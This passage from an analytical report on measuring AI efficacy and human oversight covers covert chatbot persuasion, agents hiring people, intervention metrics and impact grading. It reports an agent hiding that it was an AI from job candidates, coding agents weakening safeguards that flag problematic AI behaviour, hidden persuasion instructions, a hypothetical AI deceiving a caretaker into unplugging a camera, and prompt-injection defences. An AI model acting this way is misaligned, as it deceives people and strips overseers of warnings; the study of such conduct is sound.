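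*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people. Like the experiments above, its experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place, but in ordinary use people mostly ask chatbots about other things.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them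 had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the reason is that many people in the group never saw the covert arguments. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation in which basic income came up. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

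The effect on a whole group is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those people. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, and Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people this reached:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

This matches the measured 0.034 apart from rounding. If reach were the only problem, the effect on those people would have been close to 0.36. The arguments were also weaker, because the chatbot slipped them into conversations about something else. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

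Timing probably also widened the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had heard the arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, since it depends on what people chose to talk about, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

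The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so the persuasion was only partly hidden from them. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company that trained a model to persuade might have a larger effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a system can do once it has someone's attention, while Velez and colleagues measured what one did over weeks of everyday use. For an assessor, the first study is closer to the case of a charity's fundraising bot, because every conversation with the bot is about giving, and the second is closer to that of a general assistant.

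### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent with money can pay people instead of persuading them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets AI agents post tasks, pick workers and pay them. It is hard to tell how many of the site's employers are AI agents.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had arrived through channels meant for software. A person can also use those channels, and an AI can post through the ordinary web page, so the channel does not prove whether an AI decided to post a listing. The site's data recorded the poster's type as "human" for all 99. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all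 but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 72 (9%) carried an unverified label naming an agent or bot, and they came from only 20 displayed names. The first percentage measures posting channels and the second measures labels, so they do not show that agents' share of the market fell.

Posting a job also doesn't mean that anyone does it. Of the 37 listings marked "completed" in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 35 showed no places filled. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how its reporter earned nothing.

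Still, nearly half of the listings YeckehZaare examined were for physical tasks, which a language model cannot do by itself. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. That worker knew what the job was for, but many others may not. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on the site see a task's description but not its objective. Workers also have no reliable way to tell whether their employer is a person or a machine.

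The company Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of small businesses. When its café needed a barista, the agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Luna did not tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. A candidate who would have turned the job down if told this did not make a fully informed choice, even though everything else in the offer was true.

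Luna has less power to dismiss people. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so this was an ordinary case of a human in the loop, despite the headline.

### How to record these effects

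The assessor should record each effect that works through a person in a separate entry, marked as neither zero nor full efficacy, and leave the grade for the system's direct effects unchanged. Neither extreme fits, because the AI added 21.3 pence to the average donation, but donors could keep their money and workers could ignore the listing.

Anything the system does before the person acts still needs a separate grade. If an agent can pay a worker without approval, it has efficacy with respect to the payment, whatever the worker then does. The entries for the cases above might look like this.

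| Effect | What the system does | What the person does | Does the person know and choose this effect? | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor owns Ford stock | Recommends it | Places the order | Yes | Influence on an informed person |
| Charity receives money | Argues for giving | Donates | Yes, if the important claims are true | Influence, with the share of false claims |
| Beer reaches a convention | Pays a worker | Delivers it | Yes | Paid help from an informed person |
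| Van reaches an address | Pays a driver | Drives it there | Yes | Paid help from an informed person |
| Robbers get away in the van | Hides the plan from the driver | Drives the van | No | Effect through an uninformed person |
| Theft goes unrecorded | Sends a false warning | Unplugs the camera | No | Effect through a deceived person |
| Andon Market employee loses job | Recommends dismissal | Staff review it and carry it out | Yes | Ordinary approval step, no efficacy |

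Each entry should also state how much more often the effect happens with the system than without it, and under what conditions. An entry like "raises donations by 21 pence in a ten-minute conversation about the charity" helps someone decide whether to deploy a fundraising bot, while "is persuasive" does not.

Entries for deceived or uninformed people should warn that these people offer little protection against the hidden effect, because they don't know there is anything to refuse. They can still refuse what the system asks of them, and they may grow suspicious, so the system does not control them as it controls a motor. But the assessor should not count the caretaker as a safeguard against the theft, and should say whether anybody who knew about the theft could have stopped it.

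To find these cases, an assessor has to compare what the system told each person with what it was doing at the time, using its messages, instructions and tool records. Watching people carry out tasks isn't enough, because a deceived helper looks like a willing one. Velez and colleagues make a similar point about covert persuasion, which has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. They suggest that outside auditors repeat the same prompts over time and check whether the chatbot's answers have become more political. A hired worker sees only one message, but an assessor who can read them all can check whether the separate jobs add up to something that none of the workers agreed to.

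## Counting how often people step in

People can step in while a system is still working, as well as act afterwards because it persuaded, paid or deceived them. Relying on help during the work lowers a system's efficacy, so an assessor needs to know how often people step in.

Suppose a company's agent works for 40 hours on 50 tasks. Staff step in 20 times, during 12 of the tasks. The agent completes 35 of the other 38 and fails at three.

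- Interventions per task: 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4
- Interventions per hour: 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5
- Average time between interventions: 40 ÷ 20 = 2 hours
- Share of tasks finished unaided: 35 ÷ 50 = 70%

If all 20 interventions had come during one task, the first three figures would be the same, but the share finished unaided could have been 92%. The unaided share is more useful for deciding whether to leave the agent alone overnight, while the hourly rate is more useful for deciding how many staff to employ.

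### Measures from robotics

Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term "neglect tolerance" for how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. From this they estimate how many robots one person can look after:

Number of robots = (time alone + time helping) ÷ time helping

If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one operator can look after at most ten robots. The practical limit is lower because two robots will sometimes need help at the same time.

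Neglect tolerance depends on what happens when nobody steps in. The time between interventions also depends on when somebody chooses to step in, so the two can differ. A nervous operator who checks a robot every two minutes will record far more interventions than a relaxed one, even if the robot could have managed alone for an hour.

The best-known count for self-driving cars is miles per disengagement. A disengagement happens when a test car's self-driving mode switches off because the software fails or the safety driver takes over. A car that drives 10,000 miles with four disengagements has 2,500 miles per disengagement. California made the figure well known by requiring companies that tested cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. But a company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads or telling its drivers to take over only in emergencies.

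### Approvals an agent would need

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) proposes two measures for AI agents that must get approval for some actions. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate with at most k interventions (TCR@k) is the share of all tasks the agent completes with no more than k approvals each. The paper calls each approval an intervention, although it is really mediation.

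Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four, which need 0, 0, 2 and 5 approvals, and fails the fifth after asking for 7.

- HITL load = 0 + 0 + 2 + 5 = 7
- TCR@0 = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%
- TCR@2 = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%
- TCR with unlimited approvals = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

The load leaves out the seven requests from the failed task. Kolluri and colleagues justify this by saying that, in most failed runs, the agent kept repeating actions that broke the rules, and a real user would have noticed and stopped it. But when failures are left out, an agent's load can rise simply because it completes more tasks. Dividing by the number of completed tasks avoids this and gives 1.75 approvals per completed task here.

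Their own agent, Prudentia, defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Prudentia labels all data as trusted or untrusted and tracks what has influenced each action. It asks for approval only if an action that matters might depend on untrusted data, or might send data to someone who shouldn't see it. They compared Prudentia with three other agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were as follows.

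| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, which needs approval for every action that matters | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | 59.1% | About 17 |

The first two agents completed the same share of tasks. Labels cut the load by a third because the software requested approval less often, not because the agent got better at the work. No person approved anything in the experiment. The counts are simulated and assume that a human would have allowed every action in a successful run.

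The count also depends on how much one approval covers. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an email. The user can approve each of the ten actions separately or endorse the email once as trustworthy, which reduces ten approvals to one. On a test with simulated websites, the basic agent with o3-mini averaged 3.65 approvals per GitLab task, even though the tasks were as simple as posting a comment, because each click and each piece of typing needed its own approval.

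Like approval of a whole plan, the endorsement doesn't cover a file the agent deletes because it misread an item. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guard against a model's own misunderstandings, so it can replace human approval only as a defence against attackers.

### How Claude Code's users step in

In a February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Most requests were still small, but a few users had begun to leave Claude alone for much longer.

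The figure then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

Anthropic's staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded. The higher success rate makes it more likely that staff stepped in less because Claude needed less help, rather than because they had stopped checking.

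Among users in general, those with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they appear both to trust it more and to correct it more.

The conflict disappears once approvals and interruptions are counted together. Suppose two people each use Claude Code for 100 turns, and every turn includes ten actions that could require permission. The new user approves each action and interrupts five turns, stepping in 1,005 times. The experienced user has turned on full auto-approval and interrupts nine turns, stepping in nine times. Real users fall between these extremes, but the example shows how interruptions can nearly double while people step in far less often overall.

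The new user also has less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a command they dislike before it runs. A user who has switched off approvals has to stop Claude while it is working. Switching off approvals moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, so the rise in interruptions is partly a sign that Claude's efficacy has gone up.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users are actively monitoring Claude. This is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that these users may be doing harder work, which would need more correction regardless of who was watching. A 9% interruption rate also does not measure how many turns users should have interrupted. The figures predate the switch to auto mode in August 2026.

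The interruption rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per session. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from outside Anthropic, also defines turns by human input but combines them into sessions to study supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, people who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt about 19% of four-turn sessions at least once, and people who interrupted 9% of turns would interrupt about 31%.

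The same study found that the user affects how independent the agent looks. Each prompt set off about five actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. Part of this difference remained when Anthropic compared people doing similar work. An assessor who tested Claude Code only with experts would therefore overestimate how independently it would work in an office of novices.

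### Answering a question and taking over

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Answering a question counts as an intervention under the usual definition because it helps the agent, but it isn't evidence of the same thing as a user stopping an agent that is going wrong.

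Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of each kind of stop by its cause. These were the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
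| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions had little to do with any failure by Claude, since the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their mind. Only 11% of Claude's own stops were requests for approval, which count as mediation. In most of the others, Claude asked for information it could then use.

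A single total of interventions can make a careful agent look worse than a reckless one. An agent that asks three questions and then does the job correctly has a total of three, while one that asks nothing and needs two corrections from its user has a total of two. A developer who wanted a low total could train the agent never to ask. The assessor should instead record who started each exchange, and whether the person gave information, gave permission, corrected the system or took over.

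### Research tasks finished unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) examined how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 30% unaided. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of independence unless it is reported with the amount of human help.

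OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the 18 November follow-up, estimates how often agents succeeded without any human intervention. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
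| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could greatly affect the results, because success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Suppose those two rates never change, and researchers at first give agents one monitoring task for every four coding tasks:

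0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%

If they then learn what agents are good at and delegate three monitoring tasks for every two coding tasks, the overall rate rises by 21 percentage points without any improvement in the agents:

0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 25% = 57%

OpenAI's real mix of tasks was different, and its agents probably did improve, since sorting tasks by length removes some of the effect of a changing mix. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the mix, an assessor can keep the mix fixed when comparing months or give each version of the system the same tasks. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes the second approach. It uses the times skilled people took on 170 software and research tasks to estimate the length of task that each model could complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. METR's evaluators use this method, which compares models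 more fairly but doesn't measure how much help people give them at work.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is not the share of work Claude did unaided, because "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and a task can count even if a person helped throughout.

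### When the supervisor isn't looking

A person can correct a failure only if they notice it. The number of interventions is therefore roughly the number of failures multiplied by the share that the supervisor notices, plus any unnecessary interventions. If an agent fails 20 times in a month and its supervisor notices 90% of the failures, the supervisor steps in 18 times. If the agent gets worse and fails 30 times the next month, but the supervisor is now bored and notices only half, the number of interventions falls to 15.

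Supervisors may also misjudge when an agent needs them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over. People who run several agents also have less attention for each. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

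The rate of intervention also depends on how long the agents run in total. A researcher who steps in 20 times during eight hours with one agent intervenes 2.5 times per agent-hour. If the same researcher steps in 20 times over about 46 agent-hours (5.7 eight-hour workdays), the rate falls to 0.44. The lower rate might mean that the agents need less help or that they aren't getting enough of it.

Supervisors sometimes don't step in because they never receive a warning. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If people rely on such flags to decide when to step in, a system that weakens them lowers its own intervention count.

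An assessor can plant failures to check whether a supervisor is paying attention. In one test of human review that did this, professional testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. Their intervention count would have been very low, but it would not have shown that the agent was safe to leave alone. The assessor can also examine a random sample of the runs in which nobody stepped in and count how many needed intervention.

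### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo's driverless taxis need several kinds of human help. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote worker, who can see through the car's cameras. The worker might say whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo says these workers give advice but do not drive the car. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject a suggestion.

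A worker who only tells the car which lane is open does not mediate the car's next move. But if the car waits for a worker to confirm that it may go, it has no efficacy for that manoeuvre, though it may still have high efficacy for the rest of the journey.

Other people help the cars or their passengers without helping the cars to drive. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) presents a depot worker's account of the human labour behind Waymo, which includes cleaning up what passengers leave on the back seat. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on his way home from a party and woke to find firefighters opening the door.

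| Person | Help | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote worker who says which lane is open | Information the car asked for | Requested help |
| Remote worker who must confirm a manoeuvre | Permission | Mediation of that manoeuvre |
| Someone who drives a stuck car away | Takes over | Intervention |
| Firefighter who wakes a passenger | Care for the passenger | Separate from driving, but part of running a taxi service |
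| Depot worker who cleans the car | Maintenance | Background condition |

The number of remote workers a fleet needs on average is the number of cars, multiplied by the requests each car makes per hour, multiplied by the hours each request takes. Take an imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once every four hours and needs one minute of a worker's time:

1,000 × 0.25 × (1 ÷ 60) ≈ 4 workers

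A company could honestly report that each worker looks after 240 cars. Now suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights. Every car asks for help six times an hour, and each request takes three minutes:

1,000 × 6 × (3 ÷ 60) = 300 workers

With far fewer than 300 people on duty, most of the cars would have to wait, possibly in the middle of a junction. An average over ordinary days would not reveal this problem, because averaging ignores whether requests come one at a time from different places or, as in a power cut or a street festival, all at once for the same reason.

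*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep meeting new situations that they have no script for. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes public scrutiny of self-driving cars after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power outages. These problems can also affect people other than the passengers. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services.

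If a system runs for n hours with no interventions, the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n per hour, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 hours without help, for example, a system might still need help about every 330 hours. This calculation also assumes that future hours will resemble past ones, which fails when a company expands into a new city or the power goes out. An assessor should report results from unusual conditions separately and, where possible, test the system under those conditions beforehand.

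### People behind the machine

Intervention counts don't measure efficacy when people do the work from the start. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. If an operator chooses every movement a robot makes, the robot has no efficacy of its own. But its maker could truthfully report zero interventions, because there was no independent activity to interrupt.

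Counting hours of human work avoids this problem. Suppose 100 household robots run for eight hours a day, and 60 remote operators work eight-hour shifts to control them. The service uses 480 hours of human work for 800 hours of robot work, or 0.6 hours for each hour a robot runs. That figure is the same whether the company calls its operators drivers, trainers or safety staff.

The assessor can ask for the staff rota and payroll, and compare how the robots perform when few operators are on duty and when many are. A more direct test is to block the operators' controls in a safe place and see which tasks the robots still complete. It is better to leave the robots' connection to their software in place during this test, because they may rely on a model that runs in a data centre.

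Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, invited humans to observe while agents posted and replied to one another, but a person could also tell an agent what to write. An agent that posts on its owner's instructions has less autonomy than one that chooses the subject itself, but the two have the same efficacy if neither needs its owner to approve the finished post. If a person writes the post and submits it under an agent's name, no AI system has acted. The published text could be identical in all three cases, so an assessor would need the agent's instructions and activity records to tell them apart.

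The model supplier's records can omit a person who reviews the results later, and they can also appear to show a person who isn't there. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement in customers' agents, for instance because the agent was processing a message that some other person had written.

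## Grading the effects and writing up the result

A system that works without any human help may still change very little. A robotic vacuum cleaner and an agent that sets prices for a supermarket chain can both run unattended all night, and both have high efficacy on Dung's scale. Pearl's direct and indirect effects don't distinguish them either. When no clerk stood between the parking software and the applicants, the software had a total effect of 1. The figure would be the same if the software had decided who went to prison, because it only compares how often an outcome follows a "yes" with how often it follows a "no". An assessor therefore has to grade the size of each effect separately from the human role in it.

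### A matrix of impact and environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a scale that takes size into account. Their grade for "efficacy", a broader notion than Dung's, depends on how much control the agent has within its environment and on how much that environment matters for human life and well-being. They distinguish four levels of control:

- Observation only: the agent can perceive its environment but cannot change it.
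- Minor or constrained impact: the agent has few actions, or its actions have limited effects, which are typically local and temporary.
- Intermediate impact: the agent can make substantial and lasting changes to several parts of its environment.
- Comprehensive impact: the agent can reshape its environment in many respects and comes close to controlling it fully.

They combine these levels with three types of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs, decide on them or carry them out. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human mediation, and nobody can simply reset what it changes.

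| Environment | No impact (observation only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Higher grades mean more potential impact and therefore more risk, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight to increase with the grade. They reserve E.5 for systems such as fully autonomous controllers of critical infrastructure.

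Except for agents that only observe, an agent's grade is the sum of 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact and 0, 1 or 2 points for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Removing the human intermediaries therefore counts as much as moving up one level of impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics and accept that the weightings may need adjusting. But with any weighting, a single grade would still combine how much the agent changes, what kind of world it acts on, and whether it needs people to act for it.

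Very different systems can get the same grade. A robotic vacuum cleaner has constrained impact in a physical environment, which makes it E.3. Software whose suggested diagnoses shape much of what a hospital's doctors do is also E.3, because it has intermediate impact in a mediated environment. So is a program that controls everything in a simulated city. On Dung's scale, the vacuum cleaner has high efficacy, the diagnostic software has none, and the city program has low efficacy. Someone who knows only that a system is E.3 can't tell whether a person has to act before it has any effect.

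The two scales can rank systems in opposite orders. If the doctors came to follow nearly all of the diagnostic software's advice, the software might rise to E.4, above the vacuum cleaner, while still having no efficacy in Dung's sense. This ranking is reasonable for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's purpose, since software that doctors always follow can do more harm than a vacuum cleaner. It misleads only readers who take the grade as a measure of independence from people.

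A related view in philosophy defines agents as things that have an impact on their surroundings, whatever their capacity for thought or will. An agent can be anything from a single device to a large system of people and technology, and it has more agency the more influential the channels through which it acts. This view draws attention to channels that a regulator can open or close, such as permission to trade. But impact alone would also make landslides agents, so the view needs a further criterion, such as Dung's requirement that agents have goals. It could also rank a persuasive chatbot, which acts through people, above a robot that acts without them.

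### Effects that are neither mediated nor physical

If a Robinhood customer switches off approvals, the trading agent is no longer in a mediated environment, because nobody has to act on its output. But its environment isn't physical, since it handles no tangible objects, or simulated, since its trades transfer real property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, but their matrix has no row for the second adviser or for an agent that deletes a company's records.

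If we called these effects physical because every record is a physical state of some disk, we would have to call every move in a computer game physical too. The distinction between simulated and physical environments would then disappear.

Banks already have to grade digital effects. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose rating a bank's AI agents from 1 to 10 by the greatest financial or operational harm a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, and one that makes recommendations to a human with the authority to make important decisions scores 5. A purely digital agent can reach the top of the scale, because an agent that can write directly to a trading system or a credit-decision engine without human confirmation scores 10.

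Each agent also gets a separate autonomy score from 1, where a human must approve every action, to 5, where no human reviews individual actions. This would separate the size of an agent's effects from human involvement, except that the impact scale also mentions human confirmation. If a trading agent is given an approval step, its autonomy score falls and it no longer scores 10 for impact, even though a mistaken trade that the approver missed would lose just as much money.

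A simpler fix is to replace "mediated" with "digital" in the list of environments and record any human step in a separate entry. The environment is then simulated if nothing outside the simulation changes, digital if the system changes records that people rely on, and physical if the system moves or alters objects.

Natural units, such as money moved, records changed or people affected, also describe the size of a digital effect better than labels like "minor" or "intermediate". Speed matters too, because an agent limited to $200 per trade can still move $78,000 in a stock market session of six and a half hours if it can trade once a minute and has no daily limit. The number of tools an agent has is a poor substitute for such figures, because ten tools that only read files can't do what one payment tool can. For this reason, Narayanan and Nagaraj cap how much tools can contribute to an agent's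 risk score, and prove that adding tools alone can never move an agent into a higher risk tier.

### Empowerment

Some researchers would rather measure an agent's influence than sort it into levels. Klyubin and colleagues introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It treats the path from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses as a communication channel and asks how much information the agent could send itself through the world. If A is the action and S is what the agent later senses, then:

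Empowerment = max I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information, or how much one can learn from S about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures how much influence the agent could have rather than how much it exerts. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

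Suppose an agent has four possible actions, and each leads to a result that the agent can tell apart from the others. Its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose a gate blocks a share b of its actions at random, and the agent can see when this happens:

Empowerment = (1 − b) × 2 bits

A gate that blocks 3% of actions leaves 1.94 bits, and one that blocks half leaves 1 bit. The figures are lower if the agent can't see the block. If one of the four actions is to do nothing, and a blocked action looks like doing nothing, the two gates leave about 1.85 and 0.81 bits.

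Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to measure an agent's level of control, but they describe it as a number from 0 to 1, with constrained impact below 0.33, intermediate impact from 0.33 to 0.67 and comprehensive impact above 0.67. These thresholds don't fit empowerment measured in bits, since even the agent with four actions scores above 1.

Dividing an agent's empowerment by the maximum possible for its number of actions would give a score between 0 and 1, but this score can rank an agent with less influence above one with more. A switch that reliably turns one lamp on or off has 1 bit of empowerment out of a possible 1, so it would score 1 and count as having comprehensive impact. An agent with 1,024 actions that lead to only 16 distinguishable results has 4 bits out of a possible 10, so it would score 0.4 and count as intermediate.

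Even when measured in bits, empowerment does not reflect which actions a gate blocks or how much they matter. Suppose an agent has four actions: send an email, file an expense claim, delete a duplicate photo and delete the customer database. A gate that always blocks the database deletion and returns an error message still leaves four distinguishable results, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. It also stays at 2 bits if the gate always blocks the photo deletion instead, although this does less for safety. The random gate that blocks half of all attempts lowers empowerment to 1 bit, but it is less safe than the first gate because it lets through half of the attempts to delete the database.

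Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. An agent that sends an email and never learns whether it arrived gains no empowerment from sending it, though the recipient may act on it. And the measure does not account for human mediation. If customers always follow an advisory system's recommendations and the system can see the resulting trades, it has as much empowerment as a system that places the orders itself.

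*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act through text. It defines "effective empowerment" as the average mutual information between an agent's actions and what follows, over the states the agent encounters. The calculation uses the agent's own way of choosing actions instead of the best possible one. If an agent has four actions with different results but always chooses the same one, its empowerment is 2 bits and its effective empowerment is 0, even if that action has a large effect, such as deleting a database.

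The paper proposes effective empowerment as a proxy for capability. If rewards are spread evenly over the possible outcomes, an agent that steers events more strongly earns more reward on average. That assumption rarely holds for a deployed system, because a few outcomes, such as losing a database, matter far more than the rest. Empowerment can help compare versions of an agent in the same test environment, but an assessor still needs a list of what each action does.

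### Whether anyone can undo the effect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that reversibility could be added to their matrix. It deserves its own entry because two effects of the same size can differ greatly in how long they last.

In its February 2026 study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 100 tool calls would still have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice they must be concentrated in certain jobs, so an average over all agents is a poor guide to any particular one. A customer-service agent may send emails all day, while a coding agent working on a copy of a project might do nothing irreversible for weeks.

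An assessor often can't tell from the tool call alone whether an effect is reversible. A deleted file is recoverable if somebody kept a backup. An investor can sell shares that an agent bought by mistake, but perhaps at a lower price. The assessor should record who can undo each effect, how soon they would have to act, what it would cost and what would remain of the effect afterwards.

The time limit is especially important where people review a system's work afterwards, because they can protect only what somebody can still undo when they check. A manager who reviews an agent's deletions every Friday provides real protection if the company keeps backups for 30 days, but much less if it keeps them for two days.

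### A worked assessment: the Utah acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The pilot is a good case for a full assessment because the human role changes from stage to stage while the medical task stays the same.

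**Boundary.** The first boundary is around the whole deployed system, which consists of the AI, the app, the software that sends prescriptions and the physicians who oversee it. The second is around the software alone and excludes the physicians. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can select only from preapproved treatment pathways, using images of the patient's face and structured clinical data. It offers only treatments that patients apply to the skin and does not treat severe acne.

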